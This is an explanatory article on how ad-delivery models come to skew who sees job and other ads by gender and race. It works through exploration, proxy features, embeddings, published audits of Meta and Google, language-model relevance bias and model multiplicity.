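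An average of this kind doesn't show whether men and women refuse tracking at different rates, but a difference would skew the model's estimates. Suppose the warehouse ad gets 10,000 showings to each group and 40 applications from each, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women allow tracking. If people who refuse apply as often as people who consent, the platform records 24 applications from men and 16 from women. A model that treats every missing application as a "no" will estimate rates of 0.24% for men and 0.16% for women, when the true rate for both is 0.4%.

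The platform could instead train only on people who allow tracking. That leaves 24 applications from 6,000 showings to men and 16 from 4,000 to women, which gives the correct application rate of 0.4% for both. But if people who refuse tracking behave differently from those who consent, dropping them introduces a different error.

The way a company asks for data affects whose data it gets. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2025) measured how much people would want to be paid to share their Facebook data, while randomly varying the default choice and the range of prices shown. People asked for 22% less when sharing was the default, and 37% less when the prices ran from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100. Some groups responded more strongly to these changes and also valued their privacy less to begin with. A request designed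 to collect as much data as possible can therefore make the data less representative. The experiment did not train an ad model, but it gives a reason not to assume that a larger dataset is better.

### Learning only from people who saw the ad

Suppose the platform with the lopsided log always gives the next slot to the group with the higher estimate. The estimate is 2% for men and 1% for women, so every slot goes to a man. After 10,000 more showings, the log contains about 220 clicks from 11,000 showings to men, but still one click from 100 showings to women. The model has ten times as much data, but its estimate for women is no more accurate. Women would see the ad again only if the estimate for men fell below 1%, which is very unlikely when men's true rate is 2%.

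If, by luck, the 100 showings to women had produced three clicks, the model would have estimated a click rate of 3% and given women the next slots. Their responses would then have brought the estimate down towards 2%. So an overestimate tends to be corrected, while an underestimate can last indefinitely. A small sample can therefore put a group at a disadvantage even though chance errors go in both directions.

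In real auctions the loop is less airtight, because the ad may still win some slots for women when rival bids are low.

A platform can break the loop by exploring, which means showing an ad to some people despite a low estimate to learn how they respond. Suppose it assigns 10% of its next 20,000 showings at random. About 1,000 of these go to women and produce about 20 clicks, which raises the estimate for women to 21 clicks in 1,100 showings, or 1.9%. A rule that always picks the higher estimate might still favour men, but the gap is now small enough for a few clicks to reverse it.

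An estimate of 1.9% for women may be high enough to win an auction even if it doesn't exceed the estimate for men. If the company bids $1 per click and we ignore the quality score, showing the ad to a woman is worth 1 cent at the old estimate and 1.9 cents at the new one. If the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents, the warehouse ad used to lose every slot for women and now wins them.

To learn this, the platform had to pass over a rival worth 1.5 cents in favour of an ad it valued at 1 cent. Over 1,000 showings, the expected loss was $5, though the platform couldn't know the actual result in advance. If women's true click rate is 2%, the ad was worth 2 cents per showing and the platform came out $5 ahead. If the true rate is 1%, the platform lost $5 and only confirmed that its estimate was right.

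Random exploration also shows the ad to men, whose click rate the platform already knows fairly well. A common alternative is to add a margin for uncertainty to each group's estimate and pick the group with the higher total. With a margin of two standard errors, calculated from the estimates themselves, the total is 3.0% for women (1% + 2.0 points) and 2.9% for men (2% + 0.9 points), so the next slot goes to a woman. The margin shrinks as more responses arrive, so the platform gradually explores less.

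### Who sees the ads a system is still testing

Exploration also disadvantages the people who see ads that turn out to be poor. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, studied this by returning to Sweeney's question as advertisers. They combined Sweeney's first names with 14 common last names and ran 865 Google search campaigns, one for each full name. Every campaign used the same ad for federal government jobs and the same maximum bid of $10 per click.

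After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names. Click rates could not explain the gap, since they averaged 0.53% for Black names and 0.56% for white names. But Google had more data on the white-name campaigns. They had appeared 88 times on average, compared with 13 times for Black-name campaigns, because people search for individual Black names less often. Google had given a quality score to 95% of the white-name campaigns and 74% of the Black-name ones. Every score was low, so an ad was likely to stop appearing once Google had scored it.

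When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for search volume, the gap in eligibility fell from 11 percentage points to less than 5 and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation but does not rule out others. The remaining gap has a standard error of almost 3 points, so it could be zero or nearly as large as the original. They say rival bids played only a small part, but controlling for bids instead of search volume cut the gap by more than a third. Some campaigns also never appeared, 108 for Black names and 16 for white names. Among the rest, 19% of campaigns for Black names and 11% of those for white names were still eligible.

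Lambrecht and Tucker argue that it is unfair for a system to take longer to judge an ad for one group than for another, even if the same number of people from each group see the ad. Suppose a system needs responses from 100 people in each group before it can reject a bad ad. Those 100 people are a third of a group of 300, but only about 3% of a group of 3,000.

Their experiment did not measure such shares. Relative to Google's rough search figures, the ad appeared more often in the white-name campaigns, with 88 showings against about 13,000 searches a month, than in the Black-name campaigns, with 13 against about 4,600. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that, at the end of the six weeks, Google was more likely to have rejected the ad for white names and to still be testing it for Black names.

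Slow learning can also help a small group. In a second experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a government page about employment discrimination beside searches such as "discrimination muslim". Within a day, after 20 showings for the Muslim campaign and 18 for the Jewish one, Google gave both low quality scores and they stopped being eligible to run. Most campaigns for less-searched religions had received no more than two showings and stayed eligible. Because this ad was useful, the groups with more searches were worse off.

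Google is unlikely to have judged these ads on clicks alone. The Jewish campaign got one click from 18 showings, a rate of 5.6%. The Muslim campaign got none from 20, but an ad with a true click rate of 2% would get no clicks from 20 showings about two-thirds of the time.

A shortage of data stopped women from seeing the ad in the warehouse example, but kept the ad running in the Google experiments. The results differ because the warehouse platform acts on a low estimate immediately, whereas Google kept ads eligible until it had scored them. Whether a small group gains or loses therefore depends on how a platform treats ads it knows little about, and on whether people are better off seeing the ad.

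Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could pool data across groups. Pooling the lopsided log gives 21 clicks from 1,100 showings, or 1.9% for everyone, which removes the false gap. But pooling can also hide a real difference. If women clicked at 4%, the log would contain about four clicks from them, and the pooled estimate would be only 2.2%.

### Training one model on different logs

Search and recommendation researchers can vary the log directly in simulations. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) compared ranking methods trained on clicks from a system that showed results in a fixed order and from one that varied the order. The methods generally did better with the varied log, though existing methods often improved only slightly. Varying the order is a form of exploration because it reveals how people respond to results that the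 system would otherwise have placed low.

The effect of the log also depends on the model. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examined models that try to separate a search result's relevance from its position on the page, since people click more on whatever is at the top. If a model can represent the true click probabilities, and the data allow it to separate the two influences, the system that produced the log has no effect on what the model learns. If the model is too simple to represent those probabilities, its errors can correlate with that system's choices and bias what it learns. This result concerns only systematic error, so if a log has only 100 showings to women, even a good model's estimates can still be wrong by chance.

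An extended abstract of *Unidentified and Confounded?* explains that the same problem can arise when the old system used information that the new model lacks. An ad platform could run into this if it removed age from a model's inputs but trained the model on a log from an older one that used age to choose who saw each ad. The older model's choices could still affect what the new model learns.

Some gaps in a log can't be fixed. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) studies how to predict a new ranking system's performance from an old system's records. If the old system never varied its choices, the main problem is bias rather than random noise. In the warehouse case, a log with no showings to women, or to anyone like them, can't be used to estimate how often women would click, even if it has a billion rows.

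These papers do not measure how ads reach different social groups. *FairJob* (2024) is more relevant to that question, as a public dataset of 1,072,226 rows from five months of a real job-ad campaign, released so that researchers can train click models and check them for gender bias. They could use it to build logs with different proportions of men and women. But its gender label is a proxy that nobody can check against users' actual gender, and the data come from one targeted campaign, so they can't show how people outside it would have responded.

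Outside researchers have not been able to retrain a deployed ad model on different data, so they can't measure how much of its skew comes from the training log.

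## How people and ads are represented to the model

A model that doesn't receive sex as an input can still treat women as a group, because it estimates each person's response from the responses of similar people. Which people count as similar depends on how the model represents them. The model also needs a representation of ads, because a new warehouse ad has no clicks of its own, and the first estimates of how people will respond to it depend on which earlier ads the model treats as similar.

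### Turning people and ads into numbers

A model can't do arithmetic on a search term or the name of a Facebook page, so it first replaces each one with a list of numbers called an embedding. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025), which describes Google's ad models, gives the example of a lookup table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns. Each row is the embedding of one input, such as a word in a search. If a search contains several words, the model combines their rows, typically by averaging them. Further layers then turn the embeddings into a prediction, such as the chance of a click.

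Training, not engineers, sets the numbers in an embedding, adjusting them so that the predictions fit the recorded responses better. If followers of a fishing page and followers of a power-tool page tend to click on the same ads, the two pages will usually end up with similar embeddings, even though nobody labelled them as similar.

*Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) describes a system with separate parts for people and ads. One part turns a person's activity, interests and demographics into an embedding. The other turns an ad's content and statistics into a list of the same length. During training, the system compares the two lists with an inner product, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers and the warehouse ad's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). For one person at (0.6,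 0.8) and another at (0.8, −0.6), the inner products are:

- 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28

The first person matches the ad much better. Training moves people closer to the ads they respond to, so people who respond to the same ads end up close together. When one of them applies for a warehouse job, the estimates for the others tend to rise too. If men and women behave differently on the platform, a man's nearest neighbours will mostly be other men.

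### A numerical example of a proxy

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women, and men click on the warehouse ad 3% of the time and women 2%. The platform has pages about subjects such as fishing and power tools, and 75% of men and 25% of women follow each one. Men who follow a page click on the ad exactly as often as other men, and the same is true of women. Following a page therefore helps to predict clicks only because it helps to predict sex, which makes it a proxy for sex.

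A model that knows about one page will find that its followers click 2.75% of the time (0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 2%) and that everyone else clicks 2.25% of the time. If the ad needs an estimate above 2.5% to win the auction, it goes to the followers and nobody else. With more pages, it goes to people who follow more than half of them:

| What the model knows | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad |
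|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100% | 0% |
| One page | 75% | 25% |
| Three pages | 84% | 16% |
| 15 pages | 98% | 2% |

Each page a person follows triples the odds that the person is a man, so if there are three pages, someone who follows them all is 27 times as likely to be a man as a woman. If the model has data on 15 pages, deleting the sex column changes each group's figure by only two percentage points. Deleting two of the pages as well barely changes the result, because the other 13 carry nearly the same information.

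The model learns that people who follow certain pages click more often, without inferring anyone's sex. An engineer therefore has no separate guess about sex to find and remove.

The example overstates how much 15 pages reveal, because it assumes that a man who follows one page is no more likely than other men to follow the next. Real interests overlap, but a real history can contain thousands of events. Meta later used this property in its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which uses a viewer's embedding to bring the audience of a housing, job or credit ad closer to the make-up of the people eligible to see it.

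### A tool built without protected traits

Facebook once offered advertisers two versions of a lookalike tool, which took an advertiser's list and found similar people. One version had protected traits among its inputs and the other did not. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups had sued the company in 2018, and the March 2019 settlement required it to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests or ZIP code.

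Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two versions in late 2019. To test for gender skew, they made seven lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from all women to all men. From each list, each version built an audience of about 2.3 million people. The researchers ran the same plain ad for Google's search engine to every audience. They avoided a job ad because Facebook would have recognised it and blocked the ordinary lookalike audience.

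The list of women produced an audience that was 96.1% women with the lookalike tool and 91.2% women with Special Ad Audiences. The list of men produced audiences that were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Removing gender and the other traits reduced the skew by only about five percentage points.

These figures reflect ad delivery as well as the tool. For example, a list with equal numbers of men and women led to an audience that was about 70% men. But delivery affected both versions, so it doesn't explain why their results were so similar.

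The test for race didn't involve running ads. The researchers used Facebook's reach estimates, as Zang did, to work out how many people from two large reference lists of North Carolina voters each audience contained:

| Source list | Tool | Black reference voters included | White reference voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
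| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The removed inputs included ZIP code and interests, which are both likely proxies for race, but not race itself. Removing them did not reduce the racial skew. The new version was slightly more skewed than the old one for the lists of Black voters, and the difference for the lists of white voters was not statistically significant. The sample covers only voters in one state, while most people in these audiences probably lived elsewhere.

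Removing the traits had its clearest effect on age. When everyone on the source list was 65 or over, the new tool reached people who were, on average, about six years younger than the old tool did.

The researchers also used the tool as an employer might, to find people similar to Facebook's existing staff. They generated 12 million possible staff email addresses, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to accounts. When they showed a job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. Facebook reported that its workforce was 63% male, so the ad's audience was considerably more male than the staff it was supposed to resemble. This was a single test with one unusual employer, and other companies might see a smaller effect.

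Sapiezynski and colleagues regarded the result as a normal consequence of removing a few inputs from a system that has many others. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool incorrectly. Meta has since withdrawn the tool, Special Ad Audiences, but the reason it failed still applies to any model that uses detailed user histories.

### Which part of an ad changes its audience

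An ad's content also affects who sees it. Ali and colleagues tested this by first running their bodybuilding and cosmetics ads with no headline, no text and a blank image, so that the ads differed only in the website they linked to. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Adding back the headline and text made little difference. Adding back the image restored the full skew, with more than 75% men for bodybuilding and more than 90% women for cosmetics.

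They then swapped the two ads' images. Both audiences were still skewed, but less than when each ad's image matched its text. The cosmetics ad with a bodybuilding image came closest to an even split. In these tests, the image was the strongest but not the only influence on who saw the ad.

The skew was present from the first measurements, before many people had responded to the ads. To check whether responses mattered, the researchers let the original ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped the images in the running ads. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. Click rates among men and among women did not change significantly after the swap, so a sudden change in viewers' behaviour is unlikely to explain the reversal.

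*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) suggests that choosing a neutral image may not be enough for an employer to avoid the problem. It paired each ad for a public college with one for a for-profit college whose students had a different racial make-up. Even when the ads themselves were neutral, Meta's delivery was skewed in most of the tests towards the racial make-up of each college's existing students. One comparison showed no significant skew, perhaps because the two colleges had more similar student bodies.

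### Images that people could not see

The swap does not rule out that a few early viewers had skewed the system in one direction or the other. Ali and colleagues ruled this out with images that viewers could not tell apart. They chose five images likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The researchers showed the ads to themselves on Facebook and confirmed that the copies looked like white squares. They ran the ten originals, the ten transparent copies and five truly blank images at the same time, with the same text, headline and link.

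When the ads targeted all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for the masculine images and 44% for the feminine ones. When they targeted the lists of random phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%. In both cases, the transparent copies reached much the same mix of men and women as the originals. The difference between the masculine and feminine copies was statistically significant, with a Z above 10 among all US users.

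Viewers could not have caused this difference, because they all saw a white square. Software must have analysed the image files, and the result must have influenced delivery. The ads used the reach objective, so Facebook made these distinctions even though the advertiser had not asked for clicks.

Ali and colleagues call this automatic image classification, but they could not tell how it worked. The software might have labelled each image, for example as "sport", or turned it into an embedding without naming anything in it. It might have used the original image or found enough detail in the nearly white version. The experiment also doesn't show how the system came to associate certain images with men. Past clicks on similar images are a plausible source, but only Facebook had the records. It's also unclear whether the analysis changed the estimated action rate, the quality score or something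 else.

### Job ads with identical targeting

Ali and colleagues also ran ads for 11 kinds of job, including doctor, janitor, lawyer, nurse and lumber worker. Each job's ad had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and target audience, and all used the traffic objective, which optimizes for link clicks.

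The most extreme results included an audience that was 90% male for lumber job ads. Across all five versions, the janitor job ads reached an audience that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Most differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for 55 comparisons.

Because the ads ran side by side, the differences must come from their content and not from rival bids. But the text, headline, image and link differed from job to job, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. Viewers' clicks may also have added to the skew over the 24 hours, though they could not have done so with the transparent images.

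The team's housing ads show how easily people can misread such results without a baseline. An ad for luxury rentals reached an audience that was about 27% white, while one for cheap houses for sale reached an audience that was 49% white. A generic ad that ran alongside them, with no connection to housing, reached a mostly Black audience similar to the rental ad's. Compared with that baseline, the ad for cheap houses had the unusual audience, even though the rental ad looks more skewed at first.

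### The person in the picture

In *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022) tested on Facebook whether the person pictured in an ad affects who sees it, which the job ads hadn't settled. They bought 100 stock photos of people of different ages, half Black and half white, half male and half female. They put each photo in the same ad for a career guide and targeted the ads at Florida and North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

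Ads with photos of Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads with photos of white people. Pictures of older people reached older users. But people did not always see pictures of people like themselves. Photos of children went mostly to women (59.4%), photos of teenage girls went mostly to men (56.6%), and men aged 55 and over saw more pictures of young women than of young men.

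Stock photos also differ in clothing, lighting and expression, so the researchers repeated the test with artificial faces. They used StyleGAN 2, a program that generates realistic portraits, to make 20 versions of each of five faces, changing the apparent age, sex and race while keeping the rest as constant as they could. For adult faces, the audience was 81% Black when the face appeared Black and 50% Black when it appeared white. Clothing or background is therefore unlikely to explain the racial skew. The control was imperfect, since making a face look more female also tended to give it a bigger smile.

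Finally, they placed adult faces on backgrounds from the same 11 kinds of job that Ali and colleagues had advertised. The audience for a lumber ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's. Across all the jobs, changing a white woman's face to a Black woman's raised the Black share of the audience by an average of 14 percentage points, and the effect was smaller for men's faces. Changing the apparent sex of the face had no consistent effect on the share of women, so an employer could not rely on a picture of a woman to bring more women into the audience for a warehouse job ad.

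Cropping an ad's photo can change who sees it. Sehgal and Svirsky (2024), in *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising*, ran Instagram ads for wedding photographers with full pictures of couples and close-ups cut from the same pictures. Women's share of the audience fell from 84.4% with the full pictures to 39.2% with the close-ups for light-skinned couples, and from 80.3% to 52.5% for dark-skinned couples. The close-ups left out details such as dresses and flowers, which may have linked the full pictures to women. The ads asked for engagement, such as likes, so viewers' responses may also have affected who saw them.

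Using several pictures may not solve the problem, because the platform can choose between them. When light-skinned and dark-skinned versions of an ad shared a budget, Meta's tool spent about 64% of it on the light-skinned ones. Viewers had liked close-ups of light-skinned couples more often (30.8% against 24.1%), and the tool gives more money to ads that get more engagement. If it worked the same way for job ads, an employer could use varied pictures to reach a varied audience and still have most of the budget spent on one kind of picture.

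### How today's large models represent people and ads

Meta has since replaced the models behind these experiments with much larger ones. Meta says GEM, its central ad model, has trillions of adjustable numbers in its embedding tables and billions more in its other layers.

The model that compresses a person's history receives no information about the ad, so Meta can use the same embedding for every ad. The model that ranks the ads then weighs the person's past actions according to the particular ad. A click on a fishing video could count for far more when the ad is for a warehouse job than when it is for lipstick.

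In older systems, engineers chose which combinations of inputs the model considered, such as location together with an interest. Newer systems find useful combinations themselves. This makes predictions more accurate, but it also allows a combination of harmless-looking inputs to become a proxy without anyone choosing it.

Embeddings also affect which ads reach the auction. Andromeda, the retrieval system that selects ads for it, stores an embedding for each ad and sorts the ads into a branching index. Meta says the system searches only the branches that look most relevant to the viewer. If it skips the branch containing the warehouse ad for a particular woman, the ad never enters the auction for her, and raising the bid might not help. Outsiders see only the final audience, so they can't tell how much of a skew begins at this stage.

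An ad's content is especially important when the ad is new. Meta uses descriptions of content produced by other large models, and finds them particularly helpful for ads and advertisers with little history. This could skew delivery from the moment an ad starts running, as Ali and colleagues saw in 2019. *LLaTTE* (2026), a paper about Meta's largest model of user behaviour, found that bigger models with longer histories needed this content information to make good use of their size. Content will therefore probably remain a major influence on delivery as the models grow.

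Meta trains the smaller models that serve ads partly on GEM's predictions, and some of these models reuse its representations or parts of its network. GEM also uses responses to Instagram video ads to improve predictions for Facebook. If GEM learned to associate warehouse work with men, that association could spread to many models at once, although correcting it in GEM might help all of them too. Both possibilities are inferences from the design, because Meta's descriptions of GEM include results for conversions and computing efficiency but not for differences between groups.

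No public audit appears to have tested the embeddings in GEM or Andromeda separately from the rest of the system. Imana and colleagues ran ads on Meta's platform for a 2025 study, but they tested VRS, which acts on the audience the whole system produces.

### Language models that judge ads

Advertising companies also use language models to judge whether an ad fits a search. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two such models at Microsoft. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, rated each match as good, fair or bad. Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained for this task on 700,000 examples, scored each match from 0 to 1. The researchers kept the ad the same and changed only the group named in the search.

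Qwen-7B scored an engineering job ad 0.270 when the search was for jobs for "females" and 0.867 for "males". It scored a nursing ad 0.871 for "females" and 0.246 for "males". Replacing "females" with "women" gave similar results, so the gap did not depend on one unusual word. GPT-4o also favoured men for engineering and women for nursing.

These searches state the group, so this is not implicit bias as defined here. People rarely search that way, which is why the researchers wrote the searches themselves. But the results show that the models associate words for men and women with particular occupations. Other words that are more common in men's or women's searches might have a weaker version of the same effect, though the study did not test this. It also measured only relevance scores, not who would have seen the ads.

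Some of the other gaps may be due more to how a group is worded than to which group it is. Qwen-7B scored the engineering ad at 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", although the two phrases describe much the same people. Microsoft also altered the published figures to protect confidential information, so only the large differences deserve much weight.

*The Face of Persuasion* (2025) used AI to create versions of an ad that differed only in the race and gender of the person shown, and asked several models to pick the more persuasive one. Models that could see the images consistently chose those with white people, often giving reasons such as elegance. Kaplan and colleagues found that the apparent race of the person pictured affects who is shown the ad, so an advertiser who let such a model choose the picture could change the audience before the platform's own models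 processed the ad.

Two models can also differ on which group an ad suits. In the Microsoft study, Qwen-7B rated the engineering ad as more relevant to searches naming white people than to those naming Black people, while GPT-4o did the opposite. For an ad offering a loan of up to $100,000, GPT-4o favoured men and Qwen-7B slightly favoured women. Some of this may come from differences in the ads or the search wording, because Wang and colleagues label several of the ads differently for the two models.

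## Why equally accurate models can treat people differently

GPT-4o and Qwen-7B differ in size, design and training data, and unsurprisingly they give different predictions about which group an ad suits. Two copies of a single model can also give different predictions, even if engineers train both on the same log, for the same objective and with the same representation of people and ads.

### Two pages that people always follow together

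Suppose a model scores people's interest in warehouse work from two features, whether they follow a page about forklifts and whether they follow one about shift work. Each feature is 1 for a follower and 0 for anyone else. In the training data, everyone who follows one page also follows the other, so the two features are always equal. The target is twice their common value, which is 2 for people who follow both pages and 0 for people who follow neither. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

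**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂**

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these data perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from some pair of weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. Because the features are always equal, both weights move by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them never changes. If each step halves the remaining error, two different starting points give:

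| Step | Weights, first run | Weights, second run | Score for a person who follows both pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.75, −0.25) | 1.5 |
| End | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |

The two models give everyone in the training data the same score at every step, so no test on those data can distinguish them. Then someone joins who follows only the forklift page. The first model scores this person 1 and the second scores them 2. For someone who follows only the shift-work page, the scores are 1 and 0. If most forklift-only followers are men and most shift-work-only followers are women, the second model favours men, unlike the first, only because its training began from a different point.

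Among the weights that fit, gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches those with the smallest sum of squares, which is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0). This tendency is its inductive bias, and it depends on the task. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), where "implicit bias" means inductive bias, covers models that sort examples into two classes with a straight boundary. If such a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss for this task approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, wherever training starts. Click logs can rarely be separated perfectly, because people with the same history respond differently to the same ad.

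D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. The models differed in which variant they used to represent each cluster of variants that nearly always occur together. They performed about equally well on British people, who resembled the people in the training data, but their performance varied much more on a group classed as "non-British". Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

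### Underspecification, multiplicity and shift

Underspecification means that the data and the objective don't determine which of several differently behaving models training will produce. Model multiplicity means that several models of nearly equal accuracy disagree about individuals. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) distinguishes underspecification, where models behave differently on new kinds of data, from predictive multiplicity, where models conflict on the same kind of data they learned from. The forklift models are underspecified, but they agree about everyone in the training data.

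A shift between training and deployment data is a separate problem from underspecification. Suppose the warehouse starts offering work during school hours, and women's application rate doubles. Every model trained on the old log will underestimate that rate by a similar amount, and retraining on the same log won't help. With underspecification, one copy of the model may be badly wrong about the new applicants while another is right. The two problems often occur together, because a data shift can bring in the people for whom the models give different predictions.

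### One hundred models that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether chance in training affects how strongly a language model links occupations to gender. They trained a 340-million-parameter version of BERT, an older language model, from scratch five times on the same text, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then trained 20 copies of each of the five models, with different seeds, to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 resulting models did this about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings.

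To measure the link with gender, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each occupation, they subtracted the similarity for "man" from the similarity for "woman". They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. This correlation was largely unrelated to accuracy, so picking the most accurate model would not have been a way to avoid the stereotypes.

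In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type.

Some differences between groups in the study were less clear. Ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions varied in accuracy within each skin type, but chance could explain this for three of the four types tested. For the fourth, variation that large would occur by chance 3% of the time. With four tests, there is about an 11% chance of at least one result that unusual, even if all the variation is random.

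None of these experiments involved ads. But Meta uses other large models to describe content for its ad models, so retraining one of these large models could change how strongly the system links a warehouse ad to men.

### Counting the people affected by the choice of model

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of disagreement for models that make yes-or-no predictions. They start with the most accurate model they can find, the baseline, and compare it with every model of the same type whose error rate is at most slightly higher:

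- **Ambiguity** is the share of people for whom at least one of these competing models reverses the baseline's prediction.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that any single competing model reverses.

They illustrate the measures with 100 data points, which could stand for people who follow one, both or neither of two pages. Suppose the people who follow exactly one page apply for the job. The models add up weights and apply a cutoff, and no model of that kind can represent "exactly one". Four models tie for the best result:

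| Pages followed | People | Apply? | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| First only | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second only | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is right about 75 of the 100 people, and any two models disagree about 50, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on which model is used.

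Marx and colleagues then measured ambiguity in eight datasets about US defendants and prisoners, most of them used to predict whether a person would be arrested again. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% among models with error rates within one percentage point of the best. In a dataset on rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

In a dataset on rearrest for violent crime, 72.9% of Black people and 37.2% of white people had predictions that depended on the choice of model. The developer's arbitrary choice could therefore change the result for about twice as large a share of Black people as of white people. The figures don't show which group a given model would favour, since a competing model can reverse a prediction in either direction.

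Ambiguity measures how much competing models could disagree, but ordinary retraining may produce much less disagreement. The researchers used an exact search to find competing models that reversed as many predictions as possible. When they instead trained 1,100 models with standard software, ambiguity on the rearrest data was 10% rather than 44%, and discrepancy was 7% rather than 17%.

The models were also inaccurate, so they could disagree about many people. The baseline was wrong about 33% of people in the rearrest data. When two yes-or-no predictions conflict, exactly one is wrong, so the share of people two models disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with error rates of 2% and 3% could disagree about at most 5% of people.

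That limit offers little reassurance in advertising, where the model estimates a probability. If one model gives someone a 1.6% chance of clicking an ad and another gives 1.8%, seeing whether that person clicks once can't show which estimate was right.

### Google's click models disagree after retraining

Google's engineers have measured this kind of disagreement in models that choose ads. Shamir and Lin (2022), in *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, train a model twice on the same data and compare the two estimates, p₁ and p₂, for each example:

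**relative prediction difference = average of |p₁ − p₂| / [(p₁ + p₂) / 2]**

Estimates of 1.8% and 1.6%, for instance, differ by 0.2 points and average 1.7%, which gives a relative difference of about 12%.

Shamir and Lin report that differences between copies with identical overall accuracy can reach 20% or more, and that they don't shrink as the training data grow. In the lopsided warehouse log, by contrast, more showings to women would have reduced the sampling error.

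Even when two training runs start from the same weights, a tiny difference early in training can lead to a different final model. Large models train on many chips in parallel, so updates can arrive in a different order each time, and the hardware can introduce small rounding differences. These differences can change the final model partly because of a common component called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph has a sharp corner at zero, and such corners create many separate solutions where training can end up.

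Shamir and Lin replaced the corner with a smooth curve. In one ad system, this cut the relative difference from 17% to 7.5%. Averaging the predictions of three copies reduced it only to 12%.

In *On the Factory Floor*, Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in Google's search-ad model, which trains on more than 100 billion examples, and explain how it can affect which ads appear. Ads that people often click also tend to appear near the top of the page, so position and relevance usually go together in the log, like the forklift and shift-work pages. A model may therefore not be able to separate the effect of position on clicks from that of relevance. One copy of the model might attribute the clicks to position and another to relevance. Both would give the same estimates for popular ads at the top, but the first would underrate useful ads lower down and so show fewer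 of them.

Anil and colleagues add constraints during training to steer every copy towards the same explanation. Without such measures, copies can diverge further after deployment, because each one later trains on the ads it selected. Google also had a commercial reason for doing this, since a new model could look like an improvement in a trial and lose its advantage when engineers retrained it for production.

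*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (Schmidt and Hahn, 2020) found less disagreement among models that recommend films and music. It compared models that represented each user and item with 16 to 512 numbers and had similar prediction errors. For each model, Schmidt and Hahn worked out which items it could ever recommend to someone. Most pairs of models gave very similar sets, and only some differed significantly.

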